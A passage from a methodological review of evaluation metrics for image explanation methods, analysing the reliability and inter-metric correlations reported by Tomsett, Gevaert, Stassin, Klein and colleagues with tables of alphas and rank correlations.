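| | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The squared difference between two ranks measures their disagreement. Comparing each explainer's ranks across every pair of images gives nine squared differences, four of them 1 and the rest 0, so their average, D_o, is 0.44. The average squared difference over all pairs of the nine ranks, regardless of explainer, is 1.5, so alpha is 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of images is 0.67 here, but with thousands of images and no ties, it is practically identical to alpha.

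These are some of the alphas that Tomsett and colleagues found:

| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC-MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC-MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC-LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
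| AOPC-LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest reliability is 0.48, partly because the edge detector consistently ranked near the bottom under MoRF. Among the four real explainers, the highest is 0.37. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard values under 0.65 as unreliable. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) cites a similar minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions, but the human reviewers in that study, who rated the output of three AI systems, reached only 0.35 to 0.58.

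A low alpha does not show that the scores are mostly noise, because alpha counts both errors and real changes in an explainer's relative quality from image to image as disagreement. Human raters usually judge the same performance, but here each image requires a new explanation, and one explainer may be better on some images and worse on others.

Repeating the measurement, a check called test-retest reliability, would separate the two. Tomsett and colleagues considered this fourth kind of check irrelevant because their explainers and model were deterministic, but their metrics involved randomness. One version filled in random colours, and Faithfulness used a random sample of 100 pixels, the same ones for every image. A correlation near zero computed from 100 pixels has a standard error of about 0.1, and the average Faithfulness scores were all close to zero. A different sample of pixels could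 therefore have changed many images' scores considerably.

### The correlations between metrics, and their signs

Tomsett and colleagues then correlated the metrics with each other over the 10,000 images, separately for each explainer. These are Spearman correlations with 100 pixels removed for AOPC, using the mean colour except in the last row:

| Pair of metrics | Sensitivity | Gradient×input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
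|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and AOPC-MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness and AOPC-LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC-MoRF and AOPC-LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC-MoRF with random colours and with mean colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

They concluded that the metrics do not in general measure the same thing. The last row compares two versions of one metric that remove the same pixels in the same order and differ only in the replacement colour. Even these two versions correlate at only 0.58 to 0.77 for the four explainers.

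Noise could account for part of the first row. If Faithfulness and AOPC-MoRF had reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the 0.34 for sensitivity would correspond to a true correlation of 0.76. The 0.00 for SHAP is harder to explain this way. If errors are independent, the last row's 0.77 for SHAP requires both versions of AOPC-MoRF to have a reliability of at least 0.59. Even if Faithfulness had a reliability of only 0.1, it would then correlate with AOPC-MoRF at about 0.24 if the two measured the same thing. So either Faithfulness scores of SHAP maps contain almost no repeatable information about the images, or they reflect something unrelated to AOPC-MoRF.

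The signs in the third row are hard to interpret because higher is better for AOPC-MoRF, lower is better for AOPC-LeRF, and Tomsett and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the LeRF scores before correlating. If the table uses raw scores, the positive correlations of 0.11 to 0.77 mean that an explainer tended to do badly by LeRF on the same images where it did well by MoRF. The 0.77 for SHAP, which looks like the strongest agreement between different metrics in the table, would then be the strongest disagreement, and the negative correlations in the second row would indicate weak agreement.

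Other results in the study fit the raw-score reading. Frog images generally had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than other classes, so the output fell further in both tests. Some predictions collapse after a few pixels are changed, regardless of which pixels they are, while others hold up under almost any change. This would produce a positive correlation between raw MoRF and LeRF scores that has little to do with the quality of the explanations.

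Fragility would also explain why the correlation is highest for SHAP and gradient×input. Both give positive and negative attributions, so influential pixels are at both ends of the ranking and unimportant ones are in the middle. LeRF therefore starts with the most negative pixels, which are influential. Tomsett and colleagues found that these two explainers did worse than a random order under LeRF, although they did well under MoRF. The model's confidence adds to the problem because it was over 0.99 on 59% of the images, which leaves almost no room for the output to rise when negative evidence is removed. On the 1,600 images with confidence of 0.8 or less, both explainers beat the random order under LeRF.

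High inter-method reliability may have the same cause. For AOPC-MoRF without the edge detector, the average correlation between explainers was 0.47 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.18 for Faithfulness. AOPC-MoRF may look more reliable only because it responds to fragile predictions under every explainer. One remedy is to measure each image's fragility and subtract it before computing any correlation. Tomsett and colleagues had the numbers to do this because they scored 100 random pixel orders for every image, and they subtracted the average random score in their plots of AOPC.

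Researchers often cite this study for a general conclusion. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, conclude from it that researchers should use several diverse metrics and report where the metrics disagree. This advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from one small network and two basic metrics, and Tomsett and colleagues present it only as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable. Gevaert and colleagues later ran a larger replication.

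### Why unreliable images can give a reliable average

Most papers report a metric's average over many images, and an average can be stable even when single images hardly agree. If the typical correlation between two images' rankings of the explainers is r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n images:

reliability of the average = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Alpha can serve as r, since it is roughly the average correlation between images. The results for three of the alphas above are as follows:

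| Alpha per image | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (Faithfulness, mean colour, no edge detector) | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.13 (AOPC-MoRF, random colours, no edge detector) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.48 (AOPC-MoRF, mean colour, with edge detector) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A reliability of 0.94 means that if the researcher drew another 100 images, the explainers' new averages would correlate at about 0.94 with the old ones. Tomsett and colleagues averaged scores over 10,000 images and got very narrow confidence intervals, so another sample of that size from the same dataset would almost certainly rank the explainers the same way, except where two are nearly tied. Their conclusion that average scores don't reliably predict which explainer will do best on future images is right for any single image, but not for averages over a sample that large.

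Human ratings show a similar pattern. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Individual raters agreed little with one another. Averaging their ratings improved reliability, but it was still modest.

The formula can also be used to estimate how many images a study needs. With an alpha of 0.13, about 60 images are enough for a reliability of 0.9, but with an alpha of 0.04 it takes over 200. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses 1,000 images for its faithfulness scores and only 100 for robustness and randomization, because those metrics are slow to compute. Whether 100 are enough depends on the alpha of those metrics. A simple check is to split the images into random halves and correlate the explainers' average scores between the halves. If the halves correlate at 0.6, the formula with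 n = 2 gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full set.

Noise is a plausible explanation for a low correlation when each row is a single image, but a poor one when each row is an explainer's average over hundreds of images.

### Biases that averaging leaves in place

Averaging removes errors that differ from image to image, but the baseline value can cause an error that favours the same explainer on every image. Averaging does not reduce that error, even over a million images.

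The loan example shows this most clearly, because the attribution that uses the same baseline value as the deletion metric scores best for every applicant, barring ties. Alpha would therefore be 1 whether the baseline is zeros or averages, even though the two versions of the metric rank the explainers in opposite orders.

Something similar happened on CIFAR-10. Averaged over all 10,000 images, gradient×input ranked first under AOPC-MoRF when pixels were overwritten with the mean colour, but SHAP ranked first when they were overwritten with random colours. The average rankings under MoRF and LeRF were also opposite, with the edge detector among the best under LeRF. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps do well under LeRF because they give low relevance to large blocks of uniform colour, and overwriting those blocks with the mean removes little information. Reversals this clear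 in averages over 10,000 images can't be due to sampling noise.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six explainers under deletion and insertion also changed with the baseline value. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds a setting that can easily be left off coding sheets, namely whether the metric tracks the model's confidence in the class it predicted or in the correct class. Such settings stay fixed throughout a study, so a test that changes only the images cannot reveal their influence. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* addresses this by computing its scores under two perturbations.

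A metric can have a bias of this kind without removing any pixels. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same reliability checks to metrics based on mosaics. A mosaic is a 2×2 grid of photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes. A good explanation of the target class should put positive attributions on the first two and negative attributions on the others. Treating these as correct and incorrect answers gives the usual scores for classifiers:

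- Precision is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the target-class images.
- Sensitivity is the share of the attribution on target-class images that is positive.
- Specificity is the share of the attribution on the other images that is negative.

They tested two networks on 10,000 mosaics from all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on two small sets. One small set paired cats with sports cars, and the other paired two breeds of mountain dog that laypeople find hard to tell apart. Four explainers gave both positive and negative attributions: SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP (which passes relevance back through the layers) and B-cos (which requires a specially built network). Their alphas for the larger network, ResNet50, were as follows:

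| Mosaics | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mountain dogs | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Many of these are far above the values on CIFAR-10, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.79 for the smaller network, VGG11. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the metrics are reliable in most cases and count the high alphas for sensitivity and specificity as an advantage over precision.

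The results on the mountain dogs cast doubt on that advantage. Fresz and colleagues chose this set because they expected explanations to be close to random on it, yet it has the highest alphas in the table. They also report that B-cos gives hardly any negative attributions, especially when the classes are hard to distinguish. An explainer like that gets high sensitivity and very low specificity on every mosaic, wherever it puts its attributions. The alpha of 0.98 probably reflects each explainer's fixed mix of positive and negative values. Precision uses only the positive values, and its alpha of 0.24 is closer to what near-random explanations would produce.

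High alphas also did not mean that the metrics gave similar results. B-cos scored well on precision and badly on specificity, and no explainer scored well on every metric. Different explainers had difficulty with different mosaics. On the cats and cars, most correlations between explainers' precision scores were close to zero and the highest was 0.54, while on the mountain dogs some approached 1.

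### Repeating the measurement after a small change

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) tested ten metrics in a way that comes closer to a retest. Their software, MetaQuantus, changes the input or the network's weights and scores the explanations again. If the change is too small to alter the prediction, a metric should give similar scores and rank the explainers as before. If the change alters the prediction, the scores should differ and get worse.

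The most useful result for a correlation study is the share of explainers that kept exactly the same rank on an image after a small change. These figures average the input and weight tests:

| Metric | ImageNet, 3 explainers | MNIST, 6 explainers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight randomization | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Pixel-flipping (a deletion metric) | 0.71 | 0.30 |
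| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| A metric that ranks at random | 0.33 | 0.17 |

MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits. On both datasets, faithfulness correlation was barely better than chance. The changes to the input were tiny, at most 0.001 per pixel value, so most of the instability probably comes from the metric's own random subsets and replacement values. Exact rank is a strict criterion, since swapping two of three explainers leaves only one in place. Even so, the maximum image-by-image correlation between faithfulness correlation and another metric is likely to be low. The ranking of explainers by their averages may still be stable.

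Hedström and colleagues combine four results into one overall score from 0 to 1, which is less suitable as a measure of reliability. One of the four is the average p-value from a test of whether the small change shifted the metric's scores. If the change has no systematic effect, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a metric with only harmless random variation gets about 0.5 on this part. Entropy got about 0.2 on this part for ImageNet although its rankings never changed, presumably because its scores shifted slightly but consistently. A dummy metric that ignores the explanation and always returns the same numbers scored 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the four parts, or 0.5 overall. Faithfulness correlation did no better by this measure, with an overall score of 0.48 on ImageNet.

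Hedström and colleagues also used the four results to test whether metrics of the same property belong together. They correlated the metrics' reliability profiles and found more similarity within a property than across properties, whereas Tomsett and colleagues and Gevaert and colleagues had found low correlations. But a similar profile means only that two metrics are stable or unstable in similar ways. Both could be perfectly stable and still rank the explainers in opposite orders. Metrics may also have similar profiles just because they share an implementation choice, such as random sampling. The comparison therefore can't settle whether metrics group by property, and Hedström and colleagues note that the correlations varied greatly within each group.

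They also ran faithfulness correlation with 12 combinations of baseline value and subset size, and the overall score hardly changed. This suggests that the settings are about equally stable, but it doesn't show whether black, mean and random baselines rank the explainers in the same order.

### Two metrics of one new property

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) applied the checks to explanations of a model's uncertainty. They ran a network repeatedly with random parts switched off, explained each prediction, and used the variance of each feature's attribution as that feature's contribution to the uncertainty. They measured ranking consistency as the average Spearman correlation between samples, which is nearly the same as alpha.

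The results depended heavily on the data. Ranking consistency for a deletion metric that tracks uncertainty was 0.85 on a table of wine measurements and 0.26 on MNIST. Very poor explainers raised some of the consistency figures on the wine data, much as the edge detector did on CIFAR-10. On a metric that measures whether an explainer gives the same feature ranking when it runs again, SHAP and LIME scored at most 0.13 and the other three explainers scored at least 0.96, a gap wide enough to make them easy to rank consistently.

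Schiller and colleagues also proposed a new property, conveyance, or how reliably uncertainty in the model or data reaches the attributions. One of its metrics makes a feature abnormal and checks whether that feature rises in the ranking. Another compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation of what they should be. The correlations between these two metrics were between −0.11 and 0.09 on the wine data and close to zero on MNIST. Schiller and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the metrics capture complementary aspects of conveyance.

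Checking that interpretation requires running each metric twice. If each metric correlated at 0.8 with its own second run, an observed correlation of 0.09 between the two metrics would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.11, and they would clearly measure different things. If each correlated at only 0.05 with its second run, the highest possible correlation between them would be 0.05, so a result near zero would be uninformative.

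## Correlation matrices for image explanations

Between 2022 and 2024, three studies compared a dozen or more metrics on image explanations. Gevaert et al. and Stassin et al. published correlation matrices. Klein, Lüth et al. (2024) built the LATEC benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* and measured how closely its metrics agreed on each explainer's rank.

Gevaert and colleagues found that different replacement values for removed pixels gave much the same scores, so they recommend choosing one. Stassin and colleagues recommend using several, because the rankings changed with the value. Both findings can be true because the two score tables have different rows.

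| | Gevaert and colleagues | Stassin and colleagues | Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainers | 14 | 9, plus 3 dummy maps | 17 |
| Metrics | 12 faithfulness, 1 robustness | 6 faithfulness, 3 robustness, 3 complexity, 2 randomization | 11 faithfulness, 6 robustness, 3 complexity |
| Data | 8 datasets, 256 images each | 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | 9 datasets, 50 inputs each |
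| Rows | Images, within one explainer | Explainer averages | Explainers, by rank |
| Measure of agreement | Spearman, averaged over explainers | Kendall's τ | Spread of ranks; distance and correlation between rankings |

### Agreement about images

Gevaert and colleagues used datasets ranging from 28×28 greyscale digits to 224×224 photographs, keeping only the images that the network classified correctly. For each explainer, they correlated the metrics across images, then averaged the coefficients over explainers. A high average therefore means that two metrics agree on which images an explainer explains well.

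The faithfulness metrics include deletion and insertion in both removal orders, and IROF, which deletes whole segments of the image. Minimal subset counts how many pixels one must remove, or restore, to change the predicted class. Sensitivity-n is a form of faithfulness correlation. Impact coverage adds a patch that fools the network and measures whether the explainer highlights the patch.

Most pairs of different metrics correlated weakly, with similar patterns on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Versions of one metric with different replacement values correlated much more strongly. These are the figures for ImageNet, where "constant" is the dataset mean:

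| Metric | Constant and blur | Constant and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, MoRF | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, LeRF | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, MoRF | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, LeRF | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| IROF, MoRF | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| IROF, LeRF | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Minimal subset, deletion | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Minimal subset, insertion | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

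Random replacement values give different results from the other two, especially in insertion tests. The choice of value affects insertion more because an insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, while these deletion tests replaced at most 15% of the pixels.

The matrix is evidence against the idea that all faithfulness metrics measure one thing. It also suggests that, across images, a metric's formula matters more than its replacement value. Because it includes only one robustness metric, it provides little evidence about whether metrics for different properties form separate groups.

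Some of the weak correlations may be due to noise. Gevaert and colleagues ran Sensitivity-n 100 times on the same 256 images and compared the variance between runs with the total variance. On the larger images, much of the variance was noise. Removing random segments instead of random pixels reduced the noise, because 100 random draws cover the combinations of about 100 segments better than those of 50,000 pixels. Gevaert and colleagues did not correct the correlations for unreliability, so a low correlation for Sensitivity-n on ImageNet is hard to interpret.

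They advise running a small pilot and keeping metrics that have a high Krippendorff's alpha and correlate little with one another. In their pilot on 64 ImageNet images, they dropped every metric with an alpha below 0.3. That cutoff is too strict if the aim is to rank explainers by their average scores, since even an alpha of 0.1 gives a reliability of 0.88 over 64 images.

### The negative correlations between MoRF and LeRF

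The strongest correlations between different metrics were the negative ones between the MoRF and LeRF versions of the same test. Gevaert and colleagues define both scores as the area under the curve, which is the average output during removal. A good explanation has a low MoRF area and a high LeRF area, so a negative correlation means the two versions agree. On images where removing the most relevant pixels lowers the output quickly, removing the least relevant pixels leaves it high. This fits Gevaert and colleagues' conclusion that the two versions are largely redundant and that a study can drop one.

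However, a strong negative correlation is surprising for those scores. The outputs are logits, the network's values before it converts them to probabilities, and each area includes the image's starting logit. Suppose one image starts at 20 and averages 12 under MoRF and 19 under LeRF, while another starts at 10 and averages 5 under MoRF and 9.5 under LeRF. The first image has the larger area in both tests because it started higher. Differences in starting logit therefore push the correlation between raw areas up, and differences in explanation quality would have to outweigh them to make it negative.

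Reversing the MoRF scores so that higher is better would turn the same effect into a negative correlation, and the negative figures would then mean disagreement. Gevaert and colleagues mention no such reversal, but anyone who relies on the redundancy claim can check their published code.

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found the same two patterns with eight explainers on ImageNet. Versions of insertion or deletion that differed only in their settings correlated at 0.78 to 0.97 across images, while insertion and deletion correlated negatively with each other. They report that they first aligned metrics with opposite directions, so a negative correlation means disagreement. They conclude that insertion and deletion reflect opposing ideas of a good explanation.

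The images, rather than the explanations, may cause insertion and deletion scores to disagree. Vandersmissen and Oramas explained the correct label even when the network preferred another, and their ResNet-50 network misclassified about 24% of the images. When the correct label's probability starts near zero, it usually stays there in both tests, which gives a very bad insertion score and a very good deletion score regardless of the explanation.

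Readers can use the published averages to compare the two kinds of row within one study. ROAD is a deletion test that fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. All figures are Spearman correlations, and positive values mean agreement.

| Pair of metrics | Across images, for each explainer | Across the eight explainers' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | −0.72 to −0.64 | −0.62 |
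| Insertion and ROAD | −0.90 to −0.67 | 0.90 |
| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 | −0.33 |

Two of the three correlations change sign when they are computed across explainers instead of images. Insertion and ROAD seem to be near opposites across images, but they rank the explainers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. Deletion and ROAD seem nearly interchangeable across images, and Vandersmissen and Oramas suggest that the simpler deletion test may be able to replace the slower ROAD. Across explainers, however, deletion and ROAD correlate at −0.33, and Integrated Gradients ranks first of the eight on deletion but seventh on ROAD. With only eight explainers, the −0.33 is imprecise, although the 0.90 is clearly positive.

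This is a more extreme case of what Selbæk and Hammer found on tabular data, where changing the rows changed the sizes of the correlations. It also affects the masking table. If an image's starting output influences every version of a deletion test, the versions will correlate across images even if they rank explainers differently.

### Agreement about explainers

Stassin and colleagues studied the ranking of explainers directly. They averaged each metric over 2,000 images, giving one row per explainer, and repeated the analysis for two networks on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Their three dummy maps are random numbers, an edge filter and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. With 12 rows, each Kendall's τ is based on 66 pairs of rows.

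The 14 metrics form 91 pairs, so a few correlations would look significant by chance. Stassin and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a comparison fails. With 12 rows and no ties, the largest of the 91 coefficients must reach about 0.73 to be significant. The threshold is lower within a family of metrics because there are fewer pairs. It is about 0.64 for the largest of the 15 faithfulness coefficients and about 0.45 for the only randomization pair.

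These are the main correlations they report within families, with black as the baseline value. A dash means that they report no significant correlation.

| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Weight randomization and random logit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
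| Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate | 0.82 | 0.73 | – |
| Pixel flipping and selectivity | – | – | 0.79 |

Average sensitivity is computed like max-sensitivity, but takes the mean of the changes instead of the maximum. Random logit compares the explanation of the predicted class with that of a random class. Faithfulness estimate correlates attributions with the drop in output as features are removed in turn. Selectivity is pixel flipping applied to patches.

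The top two rows show near-identical rankings. A τ of 0.97 means only one of the 66 pairs changes order, and 0.88 means four do. No pair of faithfulness metrics was significantly correlated in all three settings.

Stassin and colleagues also found no correlation between metrics from different families that was significant for both networks, which they take as consistent with the families measuring different properties. The evidence is weak because a correlation between families had to reach about 0.73 to count as significant. Two metrics that order three quarters of all pairs the same way have a Kendall's τ of only 0.5, so their agreement would not have counted.

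Pixel flipping and weight randomization use the same aggregation rule, the area under a curve, but measure different properties. They do not correlate consistently, which is mild evidence against grouping metrics by aggregation rule.

### Changing the baseline value

Stassin and colleagues then repeated the faithfulness tests with ResNet-50 on ImageNet using four baselines: black, white, random numbers between 0 and 1, and random numbers between the lowest and highest values in the image or patch. They call the last one uniform.

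Selectivity ranked the 12 maps in nearly the same order whichever replacement colour was used, with every τ above 0.85. The rankings from the other metrics varied much more. Some coefficients were below 0.2 for pixel flipping and for one of the two monotonicity metrics, which measures how steadily the output rises as features are added. A τ below 0.2 means that at least 27 of the 66 pairs of maps change order when the replacement colour changes.

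The baseline also changed the correlations between different metrics. Pixel flipping and the same monotonicity metric correlated at −0.67 with white pixels and −0.01 with uniform values. The two metrics would therefore seem to conflict or to be unrelated, depending on which baseline a researcher used.

Selectivity may be more stable than pixel flipping because it overwrites larger patches. On ImageNet, it replaces blocks of 14×14 pixels, which hide what was underneath whatever their colour. Pixel flipping replaces scattered pixels and leaves much of the picture recognisable, so its effect may depend more on the contrast those pixels add. The comparison cannot confirm this because the two metrics also use different code. Stassin and colleagues leave the patch size setting to future work.

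These results can be consistent with the correlation of 0.85 that Gevaert and colleagues found between constant and random masking for MoRF deletion. That correlation measures agreement across images, which fragile predictions can produce even if switching from grey to random pixels helps one explainer and harms another. The advice to try several baselines is therefore better supported for choosing an explainer.

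### Dummy maps as a test and as data

None of the three dummy maps depends on the network, so a sound faithfulness metric should rank them all near the bottom. Stassin and colleagues found no faithfulness metric that did so in every setting. Pixel flipping and selectivity both ranked the random map highly with ResNet-50. The monotonicity metric that changed so much with the baseline ranked the fixed blob first or last depending on the dataset. Selectivity's stable rankings across baselines therefore do not prove that it measures faithfulness.

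The other families of metrics were better at measuring the properties they were designed to measure. Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, both robustness metrics, gave the blob the best rank, which is correct because the blob never changes. The local Lipschitz estimate, another robustness metric, rated the edge filter among the best, although Stassin and colleagues expected the filter to respond to small changes in the image.

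The dummy maps make up a quarter of the rows in the correlation matrix, and 30 of the 66 pairs used to compute each τ include at least one of them. The blob ranks first on max-sensitivity but poorly on complexity. Moving one map from first place to last reverses 11 pairs and lowers τ by 0.33, so the blob alone can hide a moderate correlation between robustness and complexity.

Within a family, the dummies can instead raise the correlation. The edge filter and the blob are the same for any weights and any class, while the random map is different every time, so the two randomization metrics can be expected to rank each of the three similarly. The τ of 0.76 on ImageNet corresponds to eight pairs of explainers that the two metrics rank in opposite order. If all eight are pairs of real explainers, τ among the nine real explainers is 0.56. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation lowers τ from 0.53 to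 less than 0.2. Some of the contrast between strong correlations within families and weak ones between them may therefore come from the dummies. Computing each matrix with and without them would show how much.

### The spread of ranks across twenty metrics

Klein and colleagues ran a larger study, explaining the predictions of three networks on each of nine datasets, which contained photographs and other 2D images, 3D scans, or point clouds (sets of points in space). Because not every explainer works with every network, there were 7,560 possible combinations of dataset, network, explainer and metric. Unlike the two earlier studies, theirs included transformers as well as convolutional networks. The metrics disagreed to about the same extent for each type of network and dataset.

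Klein and colleagues measured agreement among the metrics of one property by how much an explainer's ranks varied across those metrics. If 11 metrics ranked 17 explainers at random, an explainer's ranks would have a standard deviation of about 4.9. They used a one-sided Levene's test, which compares how far the values in two groups lie from their group's centre on average, to test whether the ranks varied less than random ones at the 10% significance level.

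Agreement depended on the explainer. The ranks passed the test in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% for four others, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, compared with about 10% for random rankings. The ranks for occlusion, which blanks out one region at a time and records the change in output, never passed on faithfulness. In the combined ranking for images, occlusion's rank ranges from 2nd to 16th across individual faithfulness metrics, with a standard deviation of 5.1, slightly above the value for random ranks.

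Agreement between metrics about an explainer does not always mean that they work well. Klein and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP with only 10 altered copies of each image and divided the image into squares of 16×16 pixels, which makes 196 squares in a 224×224 image. Ten copies are far too few to estimate 196 separate effects, so the maps were probably close to noise, and most metrics ranked them near the bottom. This shared low ranking raises the correlations even between metrics that disagree about the good explainers.

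The three complexity metrics agreed almost completely. On images, all of them ranked LRP first and Expected Gradients last. Klein and colleagues distrust this result because the metrics rated class activation maps and attention maps as complex, although these maps usually highlight one compact area and look simple to a person.

Effective complexity, entropy and the Gini index all ignore where the pixels are. Effective complexity counts the attributions above a threshold, while entropy and the Gini index depend only on the attributions' sizes. If 2,500 pixels share all the attribution equally, the entropy is 7.82 whether they form one 50×50 square or lie scattered across the image. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend new metrics or studies with human users. The near-perfect agreement among the three metrics reflects what their formulas have in common, including their disregard for pixel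 location, and gives no independent support for the ranking.

### Why the metrics disagreed

In an appendix, Klein and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between metrics to how the metrics work. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion all change pixels step by step, and they tended to rank explainers similarly. Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, which both correlate attributions with changes in output, also tended to agree with each other.

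Metrics that correct a fault in an older test often ranked explainers differently from that test. ROAD correlated negatively with the step-by-step tests. Monotonicity correlation, which replaces the change in output with a measure of uncertainty, correlated negatively with faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate. Klein and colleagues attribute these disagreements to the corrections, but they also used different baselines, filling removed pixels with black for faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate and with uniform noise for monotonicity correlation. The disagreement between monotonicity correlation and the other two may therefore come from either the uncertainty measure or the baseline.

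A metric can also favour an explainer that works the same way as the metric. Region perturbation deletes patches, much as occlusion does, and ranks occlusion 3rd on images, while the step-by-step pixel tests rank it between 12th and 16th. Class activation maps show a similar gap because they are also coarse. The three explainers of this type rank in the top three on IROF, which deletes segments, but 9th, 11th and 13th on pixel-wise insertion.

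The published ranks for 3D scans need checking before anyone uses them in a factor analysis. Faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation rank all 17 explainers in exactly the same order, and entropy ranks them in almost exactly the reverse order, with a correlation of −0.998. The three faithfulness metrics do not match like this on images. For example, faithfulness correlation ranks raw attention 15th and faithfulness estimate ranks it 4th. Tied scores or a processing error seem a more likely cause of the identical 3D ranks than perfect agreement between the metrics. Klein and colleagues released the individual scores, so researchers can recompute the ranks.

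### Property or formula

In the matrix from Stassin and colleagues, the strongest correlations lie within families, and those between families are weak or uncertain. This pattern appears to support the property account, but the most strongly correlated metrics also share arithmetic. Sparseness and entropy do, as do max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, which Stassin and colleagues estimated from only ten altered copies of each image. Both pairs would therefore correlate strongly under either account.

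A fairer test needs metrics that measure the same property with different formulas, such as the six robustness metrics used by Klein and colleagues. The local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity measure the absolute change in the attribution map when the input changes slightly. Three relative stability metrics measure the change in proportion to the original attributions and compare it with the change in the input, the output or the network's internal representation. Continuity measures how the explanation changes as the image moves sideways.

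The published ranks of the 17 explainers on images give these Spearman correlations:

| Pair of metrics | Same property | Similar formula | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability and relative output stability | Yes | Yes | 0.995 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity | Yes | Yes | 0.94 |
| Max-sensitivity and relative input stability | Yes | No | 0.01 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate and relative input stability | Yes | No | −0.04 |
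| Local Lipschitz estimate and continuity | Yes | No | −0.24 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate and entropy | No | No | 0.60 |
| Relative input stability and entropy | No | No | −0.61 |

Robustness metrics agree almost perfectly when their formulas are similar and not at all when their formulas differ. In this data, they produce at least three unrelated rankings. The local Lipschitz estimate, for example, correlates more strongly with entropy, a complexity metric, than with relative input stability, another robustness metric.

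The correlations with entropy may also come from how the metrics are calculated. Klein and colleagues rescaled each map before scoring it. Suppose one map has a single pixel at 1 and 99 at 0, another has 100 pixels at 0.5, and every attribution changes by 10%. The distance between the old and new maps is 0.1 for the concentrated map and 0.5 for the even one. An absolute measure therefore makes the concentrated map look five times as stable, although both changed by the same proportion. Relative measures can make concentrated maps look less stable, because these maps contain many pixels near zero, where a move from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a doubling. These two biases would explain why entropy correlates positively with the local Lipschitz estimate and negatively with relative input stability.

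Some evidence still supports the property account. The two randomization metrics correlate even though one changes the weights and the other changes the class, but the dummy maps may explain part of that correlation. Faithfulness metrics also agree well in some later work. *DocXEval*, a 2026 study of explanations for documents, reports strong correlations among five of them, but none between those five and infidelity.

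The faithfulness family is the hardest to interpret because its formulas vary the most. Its metrics may correlate weakly because their formulas differ, or because faithfulness is several properties under one name, as Shanklin and colleagues argue in part. The complexity metrics in these studies all have closely related formulas, so no amount of data on them can separate the effect of complexity itself from the effect of how they calculate it.

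### What a dozen explainers can show

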